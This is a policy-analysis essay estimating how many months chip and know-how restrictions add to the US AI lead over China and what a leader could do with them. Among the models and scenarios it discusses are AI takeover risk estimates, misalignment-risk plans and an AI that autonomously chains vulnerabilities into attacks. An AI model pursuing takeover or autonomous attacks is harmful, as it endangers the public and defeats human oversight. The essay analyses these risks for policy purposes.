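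| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When strong denial fails against an intelligence explosion, it still delays the 100-fold gap by an average of 1.3 years. Acting earlier helps, but strong denial succeeds in only about a quarter of the explosion cases even when the follower acts at the smallest gap Sytsma tried.

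The contrast between the columns is less reliable than it looks. The right-hand column comes from only about 80 runs. In the left-hand column, strong denial lowers *λ₁* by only 0.06, although the sampled values go up to 0.50, so the feedback usually stays positive. A larger cut would presumably succeed more often, but it is unknown how large a cut a real policy could achieve.

Sytsma did not simulate a leader slowing a follower. In this model, a one-off delay to the follower would work much like a longer head start, while a lasting restriction would also weaken the forces that close the gap. Either could make a growing lead more extreme, but only a lasting restriction could turn a fading lead into a growing one.

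### Could one country outgrow all the others?

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, published by the research group Forethought, Davidson (2025) considers economic growth as a route to dominance. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. After AGI, however, growth might become superexponential, with the growth rate rising over time. The first country to enter this period would keep pulling further ahead, and if the period lasted long enough, that country could eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output.

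Such a country wouldn't need to attack anyone or break international norms. But according to Forethought's summary of the essay, it would have to try hard. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it.

A small lead would have this effect only if growth were very fast. To produce 99 times as much as a rival following the same path six months behind, a country would have to grow its economy 99-fold in six months, doubling it about every 27 days. With a two-year lead, doubling every three and a half months would be enough. At 30 percent a year, which economists often use as the threshold for explosive growth, a six-month lead would give a country only 14 percent more output than its rival.

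Even growth of 30 percent a year is uncertain. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) assesses nine objections to it, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and finds most unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should yet be highly confident of it.

A small lead could grow into a large one if the leader could keep its research from the follower. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that leaks and spying would mostly stop once AI systems do the research, because there would be no employees to recruit or persuade and a more advanced AI developer would be harder to hack. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade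 embargo. The commenter estimates the necessary head start as "Years definitely, months maybe".

This would remove some ways of copying but not all. A leader has to sell or use its AI to turn it into output, and outsiders can learn from what they see. The leader could keep its best systems private, but would then give up some of the income and practical experience that are supposed to make its lead compound.

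### The case for erosion by imitation

Past technological leads have tended to fade. In the companion essay, Sytsma cites Britain's early monopoly on industrial machinery and American dominance in semiconductors, both of which other countries eroded by copying and investing. Many people saw the same pattern in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model while under American export controls. R1 seemed to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

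On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3, three points below OpenAI's o1, which had come out a month earlier. By November 2025 the gap between the best American and Chinese models was almost nine points. A follower got close with R1, but the gap did not keep shrinking afterward.

Imitation may be much faster in AI than Sytsma assumes. In Sytsma's simulations, the fastest erosion rate (*λ₁* = −0.30) halves a technology gap in a little over two years. Sytsma bases the range of erosion rates partly on how quickly ordinary research and development becomes obsolete. In Gan's model of AI developers, a six-month lag that takes 12 months to close implies that copying halves the gap in about five months.

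That difference is large enough to change the results. When *λ₁* is negative and hardware is plentiful, the condition *βρ* > *λ₁λ₂* holds in about 86 percent of draws from Sytsma's ranges, but it would hold in only about 30 percent with copying at Gan's speed. Nobody has measured either speed directly, and copying a model is easier than copying a whole economy's use of AI.

Sytsma replies that equal models don't guarantee equal economies. A follower with an excellent model may still lack the data centres to run it for millions of users, or companies that know how to use it. Copying a method takes months, while building a chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years. A lead in hardware therefore seems more likely to last than a lead in methods, although a hardware lead held by one country's companies is easier for a rival government to see and respond to.

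### Does AI research already feed back on itself?

The argument that AI leads will compound relies mainly on AI improving AI. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the explosion might not happen, because the difficulty of finding further improvements may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

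They look for the point at which progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. It requires

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1.

Here *r* is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have been growing about threefold a year, so *r* is about 1. The term *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point, and *c* is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, estimated at 6.5. The threshold for *e* is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

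The available evidence suggests that each point raises productivity by less than 15 percent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

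Even 9 percent is probably too high, because it relies on engineers' own estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely exaggerated. Faster engineers also don't speed up research by the same amount, since experiments need compute as well as labour. In a separate survey by the evaluation group METR, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and choosing a different one can reverse the conclusion. The table keeps their other assumptions fixed.

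| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point | Would 9 percent be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% | No |
| 3 times | 15% | No |
| 10 times | 7% | Yes |

The tenfold estimate covers the whole process of building a model, while the threefold one covers only the initial stage of training. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to that effort is lower and the threshold is higher.

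An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the last four had doubled researchers' productivity, the gain over that stretch would be 17 percent per point, above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

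Faster progress would make existing leads worth much more. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record at prediction) gave 8 percent. If it did triple, a seven-month lead would go from meaning 3.8 times as much effective compute to meaning about 56 times as much. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies or states could lead to large differences in power.

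A follower short of chips might not get the same acceleration as the leader. If AI systems doing research are of little use without chips for their experiments, the follower would get less research from each improvement in its models. It could then stay below the threshold after the leader has crossed it, and its lag would grow longer as well as more consequential. This is the strongest reason to expect a lasting chip restriction to matter more than a one-off delay of the same initial size. But the evidence on how well AI labour can substitute for experimental compute is inconclusive.

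Acceleration might also be limited to tasks that are easy to check, such as writing code and proving theorems. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that an AI system can't get good at solving problems without access to them, and that this access comes only from slow, expensive work in the real world. If so, automating research inside a data centre would not be enough to produce general superintelligence. A leader could get far ahead in coding while its lead in medicine or manufacturing stayed about the same.

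Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until another part limits further progress. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no compute at all, training would be only twice as efficient.

During a spurt of progress, a lead can grow and then fade. Suppose capability normally doubles every year and the follower is six months behind, so the leader is 1.4 times as capable. The leader then has a spurt that multiplies its capability by four, which makes it 5.7 times as capable as the follower. Six months later the follower has the same spurt, and the ratio returns to 1.4.

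## How many months does a restriction buy?

To turn lost chips into lost time, work out how long the rival needs to grow back what it lost. Suppose the compute in its largest training runs grows fivefold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed for any given ability threefold. Its effective compute then grows 15-fold a year. If a restriction halves its training compute, the rival reaches each level of ability one doubling late, which is

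12 × ln 2 / ln 15 ≈ 3.1 months.

For a tenfold cut, ln 10 replaces ln 2 and the delay is about 10 months.

Higher prices can be converted into months of delay in the same way. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that sanctions had made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. A company on a fixed budget would then buy 37.5 percent less compute and lose about two months.

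National totals are a poor input to this formula. According to the same essay, the United States has five times as many advanced chips as China, and a fivefold shortfall converts to about seven months. But in the essay's scenario, China puts 10 percent of the world's compute into one national project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 percent. The Chinese project then has half to two-thirds as much compute as the American one, which converts to only two or three months.

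### How fast do methods improve?

The threefold figure for methods comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The paper covers only the initial training of models released up to 2023, and newer estimates are higher.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) scored 179 models on a single capability scale, using the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. To separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each made up of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. On average, the score rose by 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Models at the frontier also gained about 0.30 points a year that extra compute did not explain. That gain is equivalent to cutting the compute needed for a given score about sixfold each year (e^(0.297/0.168)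 ≈ 5.9).

The estimate depends on only 12 Llama models and varies across the three families. The estimated saving is fourfold for Llama 2 and twentyfold for Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the range runs from no saving to a fiftyfold one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, used a simpler method. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median score and almost 60-fold in a weighted average. The paper's final estimate, which also takes other evidence into account, is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

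One comparison in the post uses two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about 40-fold a year.

A critic commenting on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. The author removed both, and the results fell only to 16-fold and 44-fold. The critic withdrew that point but still thought the estimates too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and partly because newer models use more compute to answer questions. Even so, the critic forecast a 13-fold improvement on the same measure for the following year, not far from the author's 20-fold.

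Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. The table shows how the delay varies with these rates if training compute still grows fivefold a year.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Delay from halving training compute | Delay from a tenfold cut |
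|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.1 months | 10.2 months |
| 6 times | 2.4 months | 8.1 months |
| 10 times | 2.1 months | 7.1 months |
| 20 times | 1.8 months | 6.0 months |
| 60 times | 1.5 months | 4.8 months |

The estimates for methods differ by a factor of 20, but the delays differ only by a factor of about two, because the formula uses the logarithm of the growth rate. The work by Ho and colleagues also allows a check that needs no separate figure for methods. Halving compute lowers a model's score by 0.168 × ln 2, or 0.12 points. The frontier has been rising by 0.55 points a year, so a developer improving at that pace would make up the loss in about two and a half months.

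The faster rates probably apply to a follower. MIRI distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that someone has already achieved. A follower can train on the leader's outputs and knows that the goal is possible. Halving its training compute might then delay it by about two months instead of three.

### Restricting know-how

Blocking a follower's access to know-how slows the improvement in its methods. Suppose the follower needs 100 times its present effective compute to reach a given level of ability. If its methods improve 20-fold a year and its compute grows fivefold, it needs 12 months. If better security and a block on distillation cut the improvement in methods to tenfold a year, it would need 14.1 months. For a level that was two years away, the delay would be 4.2 months.

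Nobody knows whether security measures could reduce the rate that much. Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher.

The two kinds of restriction also reinforce each other. A follower that can copy freely makes up for missing chips faster, so halving its compute delays it by 1.8 months when methods improve 20-fold a year and by 2.1 months when they improve tenfold.

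### Do better methods need more compute?

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that some improvements in methods are more useful to developers with more compute, whereas the simple conversion treats them as equally useful to everyone. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a very small training run. With 30 times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient. The paper attributes 88 percent of the total efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. The benefits of both changes grow with compute.

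A developer with fewer chips would gain less from such methods. In the extreme case, where all the measured improvement comes from using the same methods at larger scale, methods would not help a restricted rival make up for its lost compute. It would have to wait for its compute to double, which at fivefold growth per year takes 12 × ln 2 / ln 5, or 5.2 months.

That estimate is probably too long. The experiments used far less compute than real models do, and the paper extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A small developer can use better data too.

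Developers also need compute to discover new methods. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers from the University of Chicago's XLab report that the largest past algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. The AI Futures Project estimated that multiplying a developer's research talent by 1,000 would speed up progress only 25-fold, because the researchers would run short of compute for experiments.

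Developers use chips to run experiments and serve customers as well as to train models. A developer that loses half its compute can therefore protect its next training run by cancelling experiments or turning customers away. The next model might then arrive on time, but later models that depended on the cancelled experiments or the lost revenue would be delayed.

### When the restriction slows growth

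When a restriction lowers a rival's growth rate, the delay keeps growing for as long as the rate stays lower. Suppose a restriction reduces the growth of a rival's training compute from fivefold to threefold a year, while its methods still improve threefold a year. A milestone that was one year away arrives 2.8 months late, and one three years away arrives 8.4 months late.

The delay is larger if progress in methods also slows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this progress as a by-product of investment in compute. They measure ability by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In their model, this horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute. The milestone that was three years away would then arrive almost 17 months late.

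Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projection of its compute, in which growth slows. They estimate that AI that completes month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests, though they describe their experimental evidence as limited. The result also applies best to a developer that has to find its own methods, since a follower can use those that better-equipped rivals discover.

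### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

In Gan's catch-up formula from the opening section, *a* is the speed of the follower's own research and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The formula can be derived in three steps.

1. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*₀, the gap *G* shrinks at speed *a* + *δG*.
2. After *t* months the gap is (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*)e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*. It reaches zero after ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* = *δG*₀/*a*.
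3. A follower that was keeping pace before the stop was moving at *a* + *δG*₀, so its lag was *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀) months.

If the follower kept its old speed, it would close the gap in a time equal to its lag. The table shows how it slows down instead, assuming a six-month lag, a twelve-month catch-up time and an initial gap of 100 points.

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap remaining | Monthly progress from diffusion | Monthly progress from own research |
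|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

In Gan's main calibration, where the follower's own research speeds up over time, diffusion each month closes 10.6 percent of the gap, and it provides 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

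### Chips or secrets?

A small proportional cut in the follower's own research lengthens catch-up time by the cut multiplied by the lag. A small proportional cut in diffusion lengthens it by the cut multiplied by the difference between catch-up time and the lag. In the example, the lag and that difference are both six months, so a 10 percent cut in either research or diffusion adds about 0.6 months.

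In the model, research speed is proportional to the square root of research compute, so a government would have to remove 19 percent of a rival's research compute to slow its research by 10 percent.

Gan also tried larger changes in the main calibration.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Months added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months | – |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 1.3 |
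| Own research speed cut by 25 percent | 13.5 months | 1.5 |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 2.9 |

The first two changes represent chip restrictions, and the last represents better protection of secrets. For cuts of equal size on a logarithmic scale, cutting research speed adds slightly more time than cutting diffusion. Protecting secrets seems to work best in the table because diffusion is cut by 50 percent and research speed by only 25 percent. Halving the growth of research capacity does little because it has only about a year to take effect. By then, the follower's research capacity has grown by about 41 percent instead of doubling.

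All these figures assume that the leader has stopped. If the leader keeps moving at a steady speed *ν*, Gan's equations imply that the follower's lag settles at

(1 − *a*/*ν*) / *δ* months.

With the numbers from the simple example, a 25 percent cut in the follower's own research eventually raises its lag from 6 months to only 6.4. Ending that research entirely would raise the lag to 7.5 months, while halving diffusion would raise it to 12. So if most of a follower's progress comes from copying, chip restrictions give a leader that has stopped advancing some extra time, but they barely increase the follower's lag behind a leader that is still advancing.

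This result assumes that copying takes no compute, which favours the follower. In practice, a developer that learns a rival's method still has to train a model with it, and distillation needs chips too. If a chip shortage slowed both research and diffusion by a quarter, the lag would settle at about 8.5 months. A 25 percent cut in research speed corresponds to losing 44 percent of research compute. For a 44 percent cut in training compute, the simple conversion gives an increase of about two and a half months, the same as when the shortage slows both research and diffusion.

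### Where the inputs come from

Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months. AI Futures Project expects catching up to take about a year because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms Americans discovered. The paper gives no calculation for either number.

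The share of progress due to diffusion depends on these two judgments. In the simple version, if the catch-up time is 12 months, diffusion provides 94 percent of the follower's progress when the lag is four months and 58 percent when it is eight.

The 81 percent figure may also be too high. In the main calibration, the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. But the AI Futures Project's scenario gives China's leading project at least half as much compute as America's, and its researchers would have to be extraordinarily unproductive to work that slowly with so much compute. Gan calculated catch-up times for stronger followers that are also six months behind. The third column converts their research speed into compute with the square-root rule.

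| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Own research speed, relative to the leader | Equivalent share of the leader's compute | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 1.7% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 18% | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 months |
| None | 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 months |

A follower with as much compute as the leader needs less than six months to reach the leader's current level, even without copying, because it has more compute than the leader had when doing the same work.

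If the real follower resembles the third row, protecting secrets delays it much less. Catch-up time is then only 1.6 months longer than the lag, and by the rule for small cuts, a 10 percent cut in diffusion adds less than 0.2 months. The same cut in the follower's own research still adds about 0.6 months.

The model also describes a future period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and lasts 18 months at full speed. A restriction today could add a different number of months.

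Catch-up time also doesn't show who would win. In the run where the paused leader was overtaken but still finished first, the follower had nobody left to copy once it was ahead, and its research slowed to 13 percent of the speed the leader would have managed from the same point.

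## What could a leader do with a few extra months?

A leader could use extra months to make its AI safer, to help others prepare for a dangerous new ability, to dominate its rival or to bargain with it. These uses take very different amounts of time. Some also require cooperation among American companies, because several of them share the lead over China. A company that slowed down alone might fall behind another American company long before a Chinese one caught up.

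### Spending a lead on safety

A leader could use the extra months to slow down and spend more time studying and fixing its AI systems, though this would let the follower get closer. *Against racing to AGI* gives two reasons why the time is useful. First, if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before a stronger one replaces it. Second, testing a system for danger achieves little if its developer would lose too much by stopping when the test goes badly.

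*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts safety plans by political support and available time. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and has about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months, then quickly hands over to AI systems in a way that may be "janky". Plan D has almost no institutional support and relies on a small team inside the company with limited compute.

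Three extra months would add 2.5 percent to the time available under Plan A, but they could double a short lead under Plan C. They would move a company from Plan C to Plan B only if it was already nine months ahead. Plan C also needs a company that is willing to slow down, and *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that the company's leaders would accept a slowdown of several months.

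Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as intended. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also insists a slowdown must not let China overtake.

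A lead of about seven months is too short for all of that. A two-year halt would put a follower in front even if it needed twelve months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Amodei does not propose a halt. His plan also includes chip restrictions, protection against theft and distillation, and coordination, first among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments.

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon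 as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that fails, he wants it to resume research as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down. Under this fallback plan, each month of delay to China would let the United States take a month longer over its own development.

### What would a twelve-month pause achieve?

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader stops capability research for twelve months and moves that compute to safety. Twelve months is the longest the leader can pause before the follower overtakes it.

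The benefit comes from a stock of safety knowledge, *S*, which multiplies the monthly risk by e^(−*S*).

1. At full speed, a developer spends 5 percent of its compute on safety and gains about 1.03 units of knowledge a year. This cuts the risk at every later level of capability to 36 percent of what it would have been.
2. During the pause, safety also gets the 50 percent that capability research was using. Eleven times the compute makes learning only about 2.2 times as fast, because returns diminish.
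3. Twelve months of this produces about 2.23 units, which cuts later risk to roughly 11 percent of its former level.

The overall risk falls by less than that. The leader's existing systems are still dangerous during the pause. After the pause, the leader has more compute and so moves faster, which leaves less time for further learning. The follower's own AI accounts for 10 of the remaining 29 percentage points of risk.

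The result is sensitive to several assumptions.

| Assumptions | Chance of catastrophe if both race | With a leader's pause of about 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 80% | 29% |
| The period of rapid progress lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 87% | 49% |
| Paused compute goes to customers instead of safety | 80% | 71% |
| The follower's AI stays dangerous after the leader finishes | 99% | 94% |
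| The same, but the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed | 94% | 62% |

The main version assumes that the first country to build AI better than top human experts in every field ends the danger from both countries' systems, perhaps by intervening against its rival. That is close to assuming a short lead gives the winner a decisive advantage. Without this assumption, the pause achieves very little unless the follower also improves its safety work.

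The model also isn't evidence that a pause would work this well, because a similar benefit is one of its inputs. The AI Futures Project guessed that full-speed development carries a 75 percent risk of AI takeover, and that good regulation could cut this to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause with ordinary safety spending would reduce the risk by the same amount.

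Under these assumptions, Gan's restrictions on the follower let the leader pause for another 1.4 to 3.2 months, which lowers the risk by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, or two to three points for each extra month. Slowing the follower also makes it less dangerous, so the total reduction is about 5 to 11 points.

But the leader could reduce the risk more without using any of its lead. Raising the safety share of compute from 5 to 25 percent, by taking compute from customers, cuts the risk from 80 to 57 percent. A company that won't give up the revenue from that compute seems unlikely to use three extra months for safety either.

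### Should the leader slow down early or late?

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project argues that an extra month is most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when the risk of going too fast is higher and developers have smarter AI systems to help with safety research and governance. It makes an exception for when developers can't prevent theft and distillation, because staying longer at lower levels of capability then gives rivals less to copy.

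In Gan's model, slowing late can also increase the total risk. A cap on monthly risk slows the leader mainly near the end. Without a foreign rival, the cap lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent. With a rival racing, it raises the total risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the follower draws close when both countries' systems are at their most dangerous. Limiting AI research to older models has a similar effect, raising the total to 87 percent.

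So the months most useful for safety may also be the riskiest to give away. A leader needs its largest lead during those months, but a restriction that delays the follower by three months today may have worn off by then.

### Giving defenders a head start

A leader can also restrict access to a dangerous ability while others prepare for it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. It gave the model only to selected partners, under its Project Glasswing programme.

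Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that with help from an Anthropic model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. At the 2025 rate, that would have taken more than a year and a half. If this result is typical, a head start of even a few months could be very valuable. But Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and a count of fixed bugs doesn't show how many serious ones remain. Hospitals and power companies also take longer to install fixes than a browser maker takes to write them.

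The head start lasts until somebody else has a similar model and releases it or uses it to attack. scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview after nine to eleven months, though their lag in hacking ability may differ from their lag in general ability. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. A matching Chinese model could therefore end the head start against criminals as well as against the Chinese government. Another American developer could end it sooner by releasing a similar model.

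How much a longer head start helps depends on how quickly defenders work. If they fix half of the remaining vulnerabilities every six months, 31 percent are left after ten months and 22 percent after thirteen. If they fixed half every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, and the extra three would hardly help. If fixing half took five years, the extra three months would reduce the share left only from 89 to 86 percent. These rates are invented, but real ones probably vary just as widely between a browser and the control system of an old power station.

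Defence only requires the leader to delay a wide release, so its research can continue. The leader gives up less than it would in a pause, although the developer loses sales in the meantime.

### Can a short lead give a decisive advantage?

People who expect a decisive advantage usually argue that AI matching the best humans at every mental task could automate most work. Huge numbers of these systems would then speed up the leader's economic and technological progress, which would give it military superiority. An intelligence explosion could widen even a small lead enough to produce this advantage.

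In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project claims that if AI progress in the next few years determines the future, small differences in the enforcement of chip sanctions could decide between total American and total Chinese domination. But it expects those small differences to have a large effect on the American lead, which could shrink almost to nothing by 2030 or stay strong until 2035 or beyond. This difference is measured in years, so it doesn't show that three months would be decisive.

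The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept in *Against racing to AGI* that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has only today's systems. If AI progresses gradually, however, say through numbered levels, a leader at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

The levels are only an illustration, but they show how fast progress would have to be. For a lead to be worth 15 levels, a new level would have to arrive every two weeks if the lead were seven months, or every 20 days if it were ten.

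Their other objection is that a country probably couldn't turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. They cite a 2023 paper by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who draw this conclusion from the history of earlier general-purpose technologies. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and factories would still need time to build them even if a country had a better AI model.

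A leader might use its AI to design a new drone but need three years of steady production to build a war-winning fleet. If its rival follows the same path seven months later, the leader will have built about 19 percent of the fleet when the rival's first drones appear. Another three months of lead would raise that to 28 percent. Even the four-year American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

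A short lead could matter more in software, which needs no factory. Anthropic expects a government to start using new abilities in targeting, hacking or the control of drone swarms within weeks. But an advantage in hacking would not be enough to defeat a nuclear power, because the leader would also have to prevent retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* describes how AI might help with this by locating missiles and submarines or disabling the systems that command them. The leader would probably still need weapons in position to destroy what it found.

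A leader might also lose its advantage to theft before it could use it. A rival that stole the leader's model could erase the lead in model quality at once, if it had the chips and skill to run the model. *Against racing to AGI* cites a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level can stop the best-resourced state hackers. People generally place AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take more than a few months.

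The case for a decisive short lead therefore depends on very rapid progress, weapons that need little manufacturing, and much better security. Nobody can rule out that combination. If it occurred, three months could matter a great deal to the leader, but they might matter as much to the follower, which might need only a little more time to complete its own deterrent.

### Bargaining and setting the rules

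In one of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and blocked distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Countries want to join the leading side, which gives democracies more influence over the rules for AI and Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster and sells other countries cheap, good-enough systems that often run on older chips. According to Anthropic, democracies would have no security advantage over China in AI, despite still having the best models.

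So Anthropic doesn't think that a lead of a few months achieves much. Extending a seven-month lead to the bottom of its preferred range would take five more months, and an extra one to three months would be enough only if the lead was already at least nine months. The scenarios also differ in adoption, exports and chip supply, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the lead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the restrictions too, because they would weaken its Chinese competitors.

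Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* likewise treats a longer lead as leverage in international negotiations. A longer lead could persuade China to accept worse terms. It could also make an agreement safe for the United States to sign, since the United States would have time to respond if China cheated.

Gan's model of an agreed pause gives the minimum lead the leader needs for the agreement to be worthwhile. Either country can secretly break the pause, so both pay to monitor each other. The lead must be long enough for the leader to detect a secret programme and restart its own before the follower catches up. If the lead is too short, the monitoring has to be so intensive that it costs more than the agreement is worth. The table applies Gan's formula to a follower that does all its own research and copies nothing.

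| Follower's compute compared with the leader's | Lead needed at Gan's main monitoring cost | Lead needed at half that cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 11.6 months | 4.3 months |
| Half | 7.3 months | 2.9 months |
| A quarter | 4.9 months | 2.0 months |

In Gan's model, a seven-month lead over a follower with half as much compute falls just short of the threshold, and one extra month would be enough to reach it. Cheaper monitoring would help much more. Gan chose the monitoring cost and the value of an agreement for illustration, so the exact thresholds mean little.

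A stronger position can also make an agreement harder to keep. In Gan's main example, both countries would have equal shares of control after a race, and the agreement is worth keeping for 18.9 months. If the leader could expect 55 percent, the follower would gain less from cooperating and be more tempted to cheat, so the agreement would be worth keeping for only 10.8 months. A longer lead gives the leader more time to respond to cheating, but it could also increase the share of control the leader could expect from a race. Gan does not model the two effects together, so it isn't clear which would be larger.

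### Does wide adoption matter more?

Ding, a political scientist, argues that national power depends much more on how widely a country adopts a general-purpose technology than on who invents it first. If he is right, a lead of a few months at the frontier should matter little. Anthropic considers model quality the most important part of the competition, but concedes that China could more than make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and more effectively.

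A country with less advanced models can more easily make up for them through wider adoption when models improve slowly. Suppose the benefit a country gets from AI equals the usefulness of its models multiplied by the share of its economy that uses them. If the usefulness of the best models grows by 20 percent a year, a country seven months behind needs to use AI about 11 percent more widely to get the same benefit as the leader. A further three-month delay raises this to about 16 percent, which a good adoption policy might easily achieve. But if usefulness doubles every four months, the country has to use AI 3.4 times as widely to make up for seven months and 5.7 times as widely to make up for ten.

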